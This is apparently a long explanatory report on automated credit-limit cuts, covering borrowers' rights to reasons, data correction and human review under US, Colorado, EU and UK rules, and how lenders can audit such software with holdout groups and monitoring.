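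The act applies only if the decision "materially" reduces or restricts her access to credit. A lender could argue that a 15% cut is too small, and she could reply that it took $300 of the $400 she had left to borrow. A rate rise has to meet a stricter test, because worse terms count only if they are likely to limit, delay or fundamentally alter her access. A lender that raised her rate from 20% to 30% without changing her limit could argue that her access was the same as before.

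In the European Union, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities gave the example of a card company that cuts a customer's limit because of the behaviour of other people who live in her area and use the same shops. A company may make a decision covered by Article 22 only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents.

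In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not disclose how it had weighted that person's data. The court rejected the argument that nobody makes a solely automated decision when one company only calculates the score and the lender's staff make the decision. Because the ruling covers implementing a contract, a data company whose daily score almost entirely determines which existing borrowers' limits a lender cuts would probably be making decisions under Article 22, while one that supplied only a list of transactions would not.

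Even so, an EU borrower may not receive a letter about the cut. When a company collects a person's data, the GDPR requires it to disclose that it makes automated decisions, and to do so again if she asks, but it does not have to write to her about each decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions than the EU does, but requires a firm that has made a significant one about someone to give that person information about it.

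### Reasons she can use

An ECOA notice must either state the lender's reasons or explain that the borrower has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones the lender actually used. The lender cannot just tell her that she fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts "length of residence" as a reason, even if the notice doesn't say that the residence was too short. By the same logic, "timing of income" might be enough for the borrower whose wage came late.

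The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply pick the nearest reason from the sample form in Regulation B. In one example, which closely resembles the CompuCredit case, a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of business.

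Circulars are guidance, so the CFPB can withdraw them without changing the regulation. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. A borrower has a stronger argument if she relies on ECOA and Regulation B themselves, which require creditors to give specific reasons. The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B did not remove that requirement.

Producing accurate reasons is harder than the rules suggest, because a model with hundreds of inputs produces a number and the lender has to work out the reasons afterwards. A common method is to replace one input at a time with a more typical value and see how far the score moves. Suppose the borrower's estimated risk of default has risen from 5% to 8%. Using a normal pay date might remove 1.8 of the 3 extra percentage points, and using a normal number of days with a balance near zero might remove 0.9. The lender would list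 the late wage first. But the late wage also caused the low balance, so another reasonable way of dividing the points between them could reverse the order. A neural network that uses whole transaction histories is even harder to explain, because its internal features may not correspond to anything a borrower would recognise.

Colorado's August draft rules would have required more than federal law. If a principal reason was an inference, the lender had to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it was a risk score, the lender had to disclose the borrower's score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant paid a larger deposit because software had scored the likelihood of property damage at 82 out of 100. The act entitles the borrower to ask for the types, categories and sources of the data used, but it does not mention disclosing inferences or individual scores, so any duty to reveal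 an inference has to come from the rules.

The difference matters because a category is hard for a borrower to dispute. The August draft accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, though a borrower given that reason would not know which condition it meant or what the software had concluded from it. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, similarly argued in a formal comment on the rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can investigate what may be wrong with it.

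The Court of Justice set a more demanding standard in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested the customer could not pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell a borrower that her limit would have stayed at $2,000 if her wages had arrived by March 5.

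Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This right to an explanation applies only to decisions under Article 22, and the borrower has to ask for the explanation. The company normally has a month to reply.

### Three letters about the same cut

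The lender could explain the cut to this borrower in several ways. The vaguest letter might read:

> We have lowered your credit limit to $1,700 because your account no longer meets our internal risk standards.

A specific one might read:

> On March 9 our automated system lowered your credit limit from $2,000 to $1,700. The main reasons were that the wages we expected in your bank account on March 1 had not arrived, and that you were using 80% of your limit.

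To disclose an inference, the lender could add:

> Because of the missing wages, the system inferred that you had probably lost your job. It raised your estimated chance of default from 5% to 8%.

Each letter would also need standard wording, such as the ECOA notice and an explanation of her rights in Colorado, but the table tests only the reasons.

| Letter | Regulation B | Colorado's August draft | Dun & Bradstreet judgment |
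|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Specific | Passes if these were the main reasons | Fails if an inference or score was a principal reason | Probably incomplete |
| With the inference | Passes if the system really made the inference | Passes | Better, but should explain how the data led to the cut |

The specific letter would serve many borrowers well, because they can check both facts against their own records. But the letter leaves out what the lender concluded from those facts. If a borrower's employer had changed payroll companies and paid everyone late, the third letter would show her what to dispute.

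The third letter could also be false. If the model learned only that people whose wages arrive late default more often, no software inferred that she had lost her job. A lender that cited job loss to make the letter easier to follow would be inventing a reason. The lender should disclose an inference if its system makes one, and otherwise describe the pattern plainly: "People whose wages stop arriving on time miss payments more often."

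### Correcting the record

The right to correct data helps when the software has misread the account. Suppose the borrower's wages did arrive, but under the name of a new payroll company, and the software labelled them as a transfer from a friend. In the US, if an outside company supplied the lender with a report containing this mistake, she could dispute it under the FCRA, and that company would usually have 30 days to investigate. If her lender is her own bank and its software made the mistake, there is no outside report for her to dispute.

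Colorado's act covers both situations. After an adverse outcome, the borrower can ask how to obtain her personal data and correct anything factually wrong or materially inaccurate. The act also sets aside several exemptions in the state's privacy law that could have blocked her. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, says banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. The act itself requires less of banks, since the borrower must first ask for instructions and then request the data.

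She cannot demand correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she could correct the date of her wages but not the 8% risk estimate. A false inference that she has lost her job is a harder case. The lender could call it a prediction, but whether she has a job is a fact she could prove with a payslip. Her argument is stronger, though the act does not settle the point. Article 16 of the GDPR also gives her a right to correct inaccurate data, but it is similarly difficult to apply to probabilities. Repaying the loan would not show that the 8% estimate was wrong, because that estimate implies that 92 of every 100 people like her will repay.

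A 2012 FTC study of 1,001 people in the US who checked their credit reports with expert help gives some idea of how much correcting errors can achieve. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 13% saw a credit score change after they disputed errors. For about 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk tier. That is a worthwhile gain, but borrowers without expert help may benefit less. The study also covered credit bureau files, whereas bank data probably contains more mislabelled payments and fewer debts belonging to someone else.

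For the borrower in the example, correction would achieve nothing, because her wages really were nine days late. She needs someone to consider why.

### Asking for a person

ECOA and FCRA do not give the borrower a right to have a person reconsider the cut. She can call the lender, but that may not help.

Colorado's act gives the borrower a right to "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence available and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output and its limitations. The adopted rules require the company to confirm the borrower's request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and they prohibit AI from assisting, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a hiring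 newsletter that quotes the rules.

These deadlines are long for a borrower who is short of cash. If the lender writes to her on the thirtieth day and she replies at once, the review could end 75 days after the cut. The act does not require the lender to restore her limit in the meantime. Before the review ends, the lender's software could assess her account dozens of times and cut her limit again.

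A lender has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules set out when a company may decline a request, and the effect on small loans could depend on how companies count the cost. It is fairer to compare the cost of all the reviews with the savings from all the cuts than to judge each case separately, because the lender chose to automate the cuts as a group. Suppose a review takes half an hour and costs $20. Under the profit formula described earlier, cutting this borrower's limit by $300 saves the lender $9.60 in provisions, so reviewing her case costs more than the cut saves. But if the lender has a million cards and makes similar cuts to 5,000 of them in a quarter, it saves $48,000. If one in ten of those customers asked for a review, the reviews would cost $10,000, which the lender could afford. If it still thinks $20 is too much,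 it can restore her limit instead.

AFSA (2026), a trade body for consumer lenders, warned that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date, and that they would need trained reviewers, access to evidence and a way to track cases. The complaint about timing is fair. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months, or for staged dates that would put the most important duties, such as human review, first. Banking groups also worried about conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The act reduces that problem by letting a lender use a federal notice if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer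 Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules.

The sharpest dispute was about software that only selects accounts for a person to examine. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argued that this selection should not count as materially influencing the person's decision. But if staff consider cutting limits only on accounts that the software has flagged, the software has already determined which accounts are safe from a cut. The adopted rules presume material influence if a company looks at software's score or classification of someone before or while deciding. The company then has to show that the output did not materially influence the decision. Staney lists evidence that could help, including that the person deciding had enough time, analysed substantial other information and had authority to reach an independent view. A company could not offer that evidence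 for a fully automatic limit cut, because no person would have made the decision.

A borrower may wait some time before these rights have much force. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenged the law that this act replaced. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Crenshaw notes that the attorney general also promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and is somewhat dissatisfied with how vague the promise is. A borrower who is refused review in January can complain to the state, but she cannot sue under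 this act.

California's rules for automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027, but they seem less useful to borrowers whose credit limits are cut. They cover decisions to provide or deny a service, and only when software substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Lowering the limit on a card that still works may not count as denying a service.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the borrower to ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision when the lender relies on a contract or her consent to justify automating it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automatic credit cuts easier to justify, but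 the borrower would keep her right to ask for human intervention.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, goes further for new borrowers. Article 18 gives consumers the right to an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. The processing need not be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve the result. But the article covers only assessments made before a lender grants credit or significantly increases the amount, because its purpose is to prevent lenders from lending people more than they can repay. The borrower could therefore ask for human review if the lender refused to raise her limit to $3,000, but she would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if it cut her limit to $1,700. Most of the directive also does not apply to credit agreements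 that already existed on November 20, 2026.

### How often people ask, and what reviewers do

There is little direct evidence on appeals against credit-limit cuts, but US health insurance is a useful comparison because insurers also refuse many requests and must reconsider if asked. KFF, a health research organisation, found that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of those they reconsidered.

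Of every 100 denials, about 12 were appealed and about 10 of those were changed. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so we can't conclude that 82% of all denials were wrong. But if even a quarter of the other 88 were mistaken, 22 people went without treatment they should have had, more than twice as many as won an appeal. Cardholders may appeal even less often, because a borrower whose limit is cut usually has to act alone, while patients have doctors who know the system and have a professional reason to help them.

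Making it easier to request a review could help a good deal. In South Korea, applications for lower interest rates jumped after borrowers could authorize a company to apply repeatedly on their behalf. Other changes may have contributed, but the jump suggests that many borrowers had not used their right to apply because it took effort. A lender could simplify review requests for credit limit cuts by putting a review button next to the new limit in its app.

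A human reviewer may not reach a better decision than the software. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict loan repayment and the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk model. No matter how the model's advice was presented, participants could not judge its accuracy well, did not rely on it more when it performed better, and responded to it in biased ways. The participants were not trained loan officers, but a trained reviewer with a long queue could have the same difficulty.

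Overruling software can also make results worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. A lender could reasonably cite this as a reason to stop staff from overruling its risk model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those managers relied on their own judgement, whereas a borrower who appeals can supply facts the software never had, such as a letter from her employer about a payroll failure, which is better evidence than a reviewer's intuition.

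A reviewer who has no time to read that letter is little use to her. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Colorado's ban on AI assistance may help prevent such token reviews, although it will also make reviews slower. It would be better still to require lenders to record what each reviewer looked at, as Thornhill proposed, and how often reviewers changed the result.

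Those records could also help borrowers who never appeal. If reviewers restored the limits of 40% of the people who appealed after a late wage, mostly because payroll had been delayed, the lender would have a strong reason to make its software wait longer before cutting anyone's limit.

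## Testing, monitoring and independent audit of the lender's model

A human reviewer can correct one borrower's limit, but sees only one file at a time and so learns little about whether cutting the limits of thousands of people with late wages does more harm than good. Finding out requires examining the risk model, the rule that turns a score into a new limit, and what happened to the borrowers afterwards.

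### Who checks the system

| Check | Who does it | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | Specialists who did not build the model | Design, past data and test results, unless a vendor withholds them | Effects that begin only when the software starts changing accounts |
| Monitoring during use | The team that runs the system | Live data, scores, changes and repayments | Harm that looks like an accurate forecast |
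| Internal audit | The lender's own auditors | Policies, validation reports and logs | A harmful system that followed every procedure |
| Independent audit | An outside firm or research group | Whatever the lender or the law lets it see | Anything the lender leaves out |
| Supervision | A regulator's examiners | Any records they have the legal power to demand | Problems between examinations, and lenders outside their remit |

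A validator typically tests the model on borrowers whose records the developers did not use, and checks whether its assumptions make sense. These checks catch many of the possible problems with a score that only ranks new applicants. They catch fewer when software changes the terms of existing accounts, because the past data were collected before the software began making changes.

Monitoring could fill that gap, but the usual reports compare forecasts with defaults, and a lender can pass that test even when its credit cuts cause defaults. Internal auditors mostly check whether the bank follows a sound process. They may confirm that a validator approved the model and that the monthly reports arrived without learning how the cuts affected borrowers.

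An outside auditor has less reason than the lender's own staff to protect the system, though a firm that the lender pays and can replace still has some reason to please the lender. The auditor's access matters as much as her independence. If she can only submit invented borrower profiles and read their scores, she may discover that the model penalises borrowers whose wages arrive late. With account records, she can also see whose credit limits fell. To learn what the cuts caused, she needs a comparison group, which the lender has to set up in advance.

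### Controls for software that acts

Software that cuts credit limits needs some controls that an ordinary credit score does not, because a score has no effect until somebody uses it. The software acts on people who already owe money, can act on the same person again the next month, and can reach thousands of people before anyone checks its decisions.

The lender should write down what the software may do. For a credit card, the lender might let the software lower the unused part of a limit or offer a later due date, but not raise a rate or set a limit below what the borrower owes. The last restriction would have prevented the fees that CompuCredit charged after cutting limits below balances. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of new US material for bank examiners, adds that this record should cover who may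 start the system, which data it may use, and when a person must review its work or suspend it.

Caps on the size and frequency of changes have different effects. In the earlier example of a spiral, the borrower's limit fell in steps from $2,000 to $1,400 and her extra risk settled at 8 percentage points. A rule of one cut per quarter would only have slowed the spiral, although it would have given the lender time to notice. A $200 cap on the total reduction would have stopped the spiral at once, with her extra risk at about 5.3 points.

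Anyone who wants to rebuild a decision later needs more than the score. By the time the borrower complains, the data company may have relabelled her wages and the lender may have retrained its model twice. The log has to keep:

- the data as they stood on the day, with the label on each payment
- the versions of the model and the decision rule
- the score, and the old and new limits
- whether the account was in a holdout group
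- any later change by a member of staff

Keeping years of people's bank transactions is a privacy risk. A lender could delete the transactions early and keep only the features computed from them, but it could then no longer check whether the software had mislabelled somebody's pay. The deletion date should therefore come after the deadline for complaints.

The lender also needs to measure outcomes by group, including how often the software cuts limits, how many people then miss payments or default, and how many win on review. US card issuers are not allowed to collect data on race or ethnicity, so testers often estimate them from names and addresses. Those estimates are wrong for many individuals but can still reveal a large difference between groups. Recent amendments to the EU AI Act make such testing easier but do not require it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments,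 now in force, extend the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary.

Finally, the software needs to halt automatically when it goes wrong. For example, suppose a lender normally cuts 5,000 credit limits a quarter, or about 55 a day. A large payroll company changes the name on its payments, and the software wrongly records 4,000 people as having missed their wages. If the lender has set the software to halt at three times the usual daily number, it will wrongly cut about 170 limits before a person investigates, instead of 4,000. Other sensible triggers for a halt include a jump in successful appeals, a break in the bank feed, and evidence from a holdout group that the cuts are raising defaults.

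### Auditing 10,000 limit cuts

Suppose a lender's software flags 10,000 accounts for a credit limit cut. The lender picks 500 at random and leaves their limits alone for a year, even if the software flags them again. It lowers the limits on the other 9,500. Because chance decides which group each account goes into, lost jobs and bad habits should be about equally common in both.

A year later, 1,140 of the 9,500 borrowers with lower limits have defaulted, or 12%. Among the 500 in the holdout group, 45 have defaulted, or 9%. To see whether luck could explain the gap of 3 percentage points, the lender calculates its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the gap:

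√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 9,500 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives about 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the lender repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. Zero lies outside the interval, so the lender has fairly good evidence that its cuts raise default. The size of the increase is much less certain. The best estimate is 285 extra defaults among the 9,500, but the interval runs from about 40 to 530.

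Suppose that a tenth of the flagged borrowers are vulnerable, perhaps because they have just lost their jobs, and that the cuts raise their default rate by the same 3 points. The lender is now comparing 950 people with 50, and a single default among the 50 changes that group's rate by 2 points. The standard error rises to 4.2 points, and the interval runs from about −5 to 11. Reporting "no significant effect on vulnerable customers" would be statistically correct but badly misleading, because the comparison is too small to reliably detect a 3-point increase.

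The table is based on assumed true default rates of 12% with a cut and 9% without one. The last column shows how often an audit of each size would find a gap that chance could not easily explain.

| Comparison | Limits cut | Held out | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts | 9,500 | 500 | 1.3 | 62% |
| All flagged accounts, larger holdout | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 87% |
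| Vulnerable borrowers | 950 | 50 | 4.2 | 11% |
| Vulnerable borrowers, half held out | 500 | 500 | 1.9 | 34% |
| Vulnerable borrowers at ten such lenders | 9,500 | 500 | 1.3 | 62% |

Even the main audit would miss a real harm of this size nearly four times in ten. Most of its uncertainty comes from the 500 held-out accounts, so doubling that group would make the audit much more precise, while cutting limits on more accounts would hardly help.

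The lender can hold out a larger share of vulnerable borrowers, but even half of them are too few for a reliable result. It could combine results from several quarters or pool them with other lenders' results. It could also count events that happen sooner and to more people than default does, such as missed payments or returned direct debits, though these are less serious.

When the evidence is thin, it may be better for the lender to allow automatic cuts for vulnerable borrowers only after showing that any increase in default is probably below, say, 2 percentage points. Here the interval reaches 11 points, so the software would have to leave these borrowers' terms unchanged or refer their cases to a person. Under the usual approach, the cuts continue until someone proves harm, which takes longest for the smallest groups.

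The lender should choose the groups, the outcome and the date of the comparison before it sees any results. If it tests 20 groups that the cuts do not affect, at least one will probably, by chance, appear to be affected. The date matters because effects can reverse over time, as they did with larger minimum payments in Mexico.

### Repair when nobody knows whom the cut harmed

Some mistakes are easy to trace. If the software misread a payroll company's new name, the lender can use the log to find every borrower affected. It can then restore their limits, refund any fees that resulted from the cuts, and correct what it told the credit bureaus. It should do this even for borrowers who never noticed or complained.

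In the audit, the cuts raised the number of defaults by about 285, to 1,140, but no record shows which defaults they caused. (If the cuts also prevented some defaults, they must have caused more than 285 others.) The lender can easily restore the limits of the 8,360 borrowers who did not default. It could pay each of the 1,140 who did a quarter of the cost of defaulting, but this would undercompensate the people harmed by the cuts and compensate others who were not. It could instead remove all 1,140 defaults from the credit files, but this would also clear the defaults of about 855 people who would have defaulted anyway, and would hide useful information from other lenders.

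I would not expect one answer to fit every cost.

Waiving its own late fees for all 1,140 people costs the lender little, and none of them has to prove what caused their default. Credit files are harder to correct, and a note that the lender had cut the borrower's limit before the default might be a fair compromise.

The lender also has to correct its model. The holdout group's 9% is a better estimate than 12% of how risky these borrowers are when the lender leaves their terms unchanged.

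### Whether a holdout is fair

The borrowers whom the lottery places in this holdout group keep the terms they already have, and the lender applies a change of unknown effect to everybody else. Without the lottery, it would apply that change to all 10,000 borrowers, so deciding by lottery how to treat people in debt is less callous than it may sound.

The objection to the lottery is stronger if credit cuts protect borrowers. A borrower who would have gambled away her remaining credit is worse off in the holdout group, where her limit is not cut. The lottery is therefore fair only while the lender is unsure which treatment is better, and the lender should set a rule in advance for ending it early if the answer becomes clear. The lender should also exclude anyone who has asked for a lower limit and any account on which the law requires it to act, so the results will not apply to those borrowers.

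Holdouts are harder to defend when the change is probably helpful, such as moving a due date to just after payday. The lender could instead introduce the change to borrowers in stages, in an order chosen at random. Everyone would get the later date within a few months, and borrowers still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

Consent is also a problem, because borrowers who know they are in a test may behave differently. The Mexican bank did not tell its customers that their new terms were part of an experiment. A lender could at least tell all customers that it runs such experiments, have someone outside the company approve each one, and publish the results.

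### US guidance that banks may ignore

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC) replaced their main guidance on models with the jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers validation, monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank adds controls, such as limits on the model's use.

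A bank could build a decent programme from this guidance, but following it is optional. The regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act against illegal conduct or unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its definitions also limit its value to borrowers. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are harms to the bank, such as losses and errors in the bank's accounts. The 285 extra defaults would count if they cost the bank money, but might not if the bank still profited. Its definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That definition covers the model that estimates default, but may not cover a handwritten rule that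 takes 15% off a limit when wages are a week late, even though that rule changes the borrower's terms.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance and bank safety. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new text drops explicit expectations about the role of boards. Bankers welcomed the extra freedom. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework suited large language models badly, but warns that regulators have removed it without replacing it.

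On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It has sixteen components in six pillars:

- purpose: what the system may do
- risk: what follows if its output or action is wrong
- control: how the bank prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions
- oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it
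- resilience: how the bank contains failures, recovers and makes repairs
- assurance: the evidence that the controls keep working

Much of this suits automatic limit cuts. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, an examiner should focus more on what a limit-cutting rule can do than on how sophisticated it is. Morrison Foerster's summary also includes monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, which is the right approach for small vulnerable groups. However, the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and to agents, and refers examiners to the April guidance for ordinary models. A default model combined with a handwritten rule therefore doesn't fit neatly under either document.

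The OCC's framework is also not binding. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that it is a resource for examiners and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework may still influence banks, since they will want to be ready for examiners' questions.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group argued that the OCC's framework lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, while models may reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. This is somewhat overstated, because ECOA still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The group's other criticisms are stronger. Phillip Basil, one of its directors,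 said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary gives some support to both points. It lists things that a board "may" do, including setting a separate appetite for AI risk, although the OCC says elsewhere that banks need not define one.

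A week earlier, Better Markets had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. For credit-limit cuts, the audits would probably be more useful than the explanations, because a borrower can receive an accurate explanation of her cut without anyone learning that such cuts raise the default rate by 3 percentage points.

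US bank supervision, by contrast, is narrowing. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two agencies told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look. Harm to borrowers that does not threaten the bank could easily fall outside that focus. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that these policies hinder oversight of risks from AI.

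### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will bind lenders. Its high-risk uses include systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it, and build in logging and human oversight. A lender that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs and, before first use, assess its likely effect on fundamental rights.

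These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick, systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. This gives developers a reason to launch before that date. Lenders that retrain their models every few months will need to know what counts as a substantial modification.

It is less certain that the duties cover account management. The wording does not mention new loans, and this part of the list covers the "enjoyment" of essential services as well as access to them. A model that recalculates an existing borrower's chance of default every day seems to evaluate her creditworthiness, whatever the lender then does with the result. A lender could argue that it is only managing money it has already lent. This argument looks weak for a limit cut, which takes away credit she could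 have used, and stronger for software that only chooses a collection date. A rule written by people, with no model behind it, is probably not an AI system under the Act. Colorado avoided much of this uncertainty by naming loan servicing in its rules, as PYMNTS noted.

Even where the Act applies, it lets the developer of a credit-scoring system assess its own compliance and does not require an independent audit. Lenders must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, generally at least six months. An audit that counts defaults over a year would need the logs to be kept for longer.

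### The Consumer Duty and the FCA's review

The UK relies on a broader rule, the FCA's Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and in particular to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must monitor the outcomes customers get, including whether some groups fare worse than others, and the board must review the results at least once a year. The duty continues after a firm has sold the product, so it clearly applies to a cut in the credit limit on an existing card.

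Once an audit has shown a lender that its credit cuts raise default by about 3 percentage points, the lender can hardly call the next 285 defaults unforeseeable. A lender might therefore conclude that it is safer not to run the audit. The duty to monitor outcomes is meant to prevent this, but it does not specify a holdout group, so a lender could cite accurate forecasts and a low number of complaints instead.

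The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by executive director Sheldon Mills, drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and made seven recommendations, including closer monitoring of the move to autonomous models. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the review proposed no AI-specific regulation but called for a shift from validating models at launch towards monitoring them live. The review also says firms should be able to reconstruct the basis for a decision, and raises doubts about whether human oversight works when the person reviewing a decision lacks the right information.

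One of its suggestions, that firms might automate more freely when an action is routine and easy to reverse, needs care in lending. A lender can restore a borrower's old limit in seconds, but it cannot undo any harm the cut caused in the meantime. For example, the borrower might have been unable to pay for a car repair and lost shifts at work.

The review recognises that automation will strain the Consumer Duty. When AI makes thousands of small decisions over time, a customer's single consent at the start may no longer be enough. This applies to a borrower who agreed once to share her bank data with a lender that now reads it every day. Automation may also make it harder to hold individual managers responsible under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. The FCA nevertheless says that relying on these two regimes has helped it keep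 pace with AI.

Jaywing, a consultancy, complains that the review says little about what evidence would show compliance in a highly automated system. It adds that most lenders have data scientists who want live AI, but validation teams that still approve models at a single point in time. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* said a publication on good and poor practice was due later in the year. It would be useful for that publication to include a worked example of a holdout audit.

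### What regulators can learn from lenders' records

A regulator can also analyse the records itself, as the Competition Authority of Kenya did with lenders' transaction-level data in an inquiry into digital credit. In a toolkit for Innovations for Poverty Action that draws on that inquiry, Putman recommends that the regulator first decide what analysis it needs, then how to keep the data secure, and only then what to request. This avoids collecting sensitive records that turn out to be useless.

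Lenders' records are more accurate than people's memories of how much they borrowed and when, and they avoid the problem of borrowers understating their debts out of embarrassment. The records also cost less to collect than survey data, though a regulator needs skilled staff to analyse them. Putman suggests that a regulator with a continuous feed of these records could detect some harms almost immediately.

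The main advantage is that a regulator can combine data from several lenders. Putman points out that several loans may each look affordable while the total is not. A regulator could see that four lenders had cut one borrower's limits within a month, and whether each cut followed her late wage or another lender's cut. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, risks shift from single firms towards the whole system as AI moves from recommending to acting. A regulator could also pool holdout results from ten lenders to include as many vulnerable borrowers as the last row of the audit table lists. It would still have to check each lender separately, because the pooled average could hide one lender's harmful rule.

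To do any of this, the regulator has to request fields that show why a limit fell and whether the account was in a holdout group. A list of loans and repayments shows neither. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem in 2010, when credit files recorded lower limits but not the reasons for them.

Some harms never appear in lenders' records. Putman cites debt collectors who shame borrowers by texting their friends, and fraudulent lending apps whose operators would not answer a request for data. The records also do not show whether someone paid late because she misunderstood the terms or because she had no money. Surveys found that 31% of mobile-money users in Uganda had been overcharged, compared with 3% in Kenya. Such overcharging tends to happen in cash, so the companies' records would probably not have revealed it. Regulators therefore still need complaints and interviews.

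### Cost and secrecy

Lenders object that testing, monitoring and audit are expensive, particularly for small firms. *AI, access and accountability*, by the CCTA, a trade body for UK lenders, warns that without clear expectations on testing and monitoring, the largest firms will in effect set the standard and smaller ones will struggle to enter the market.

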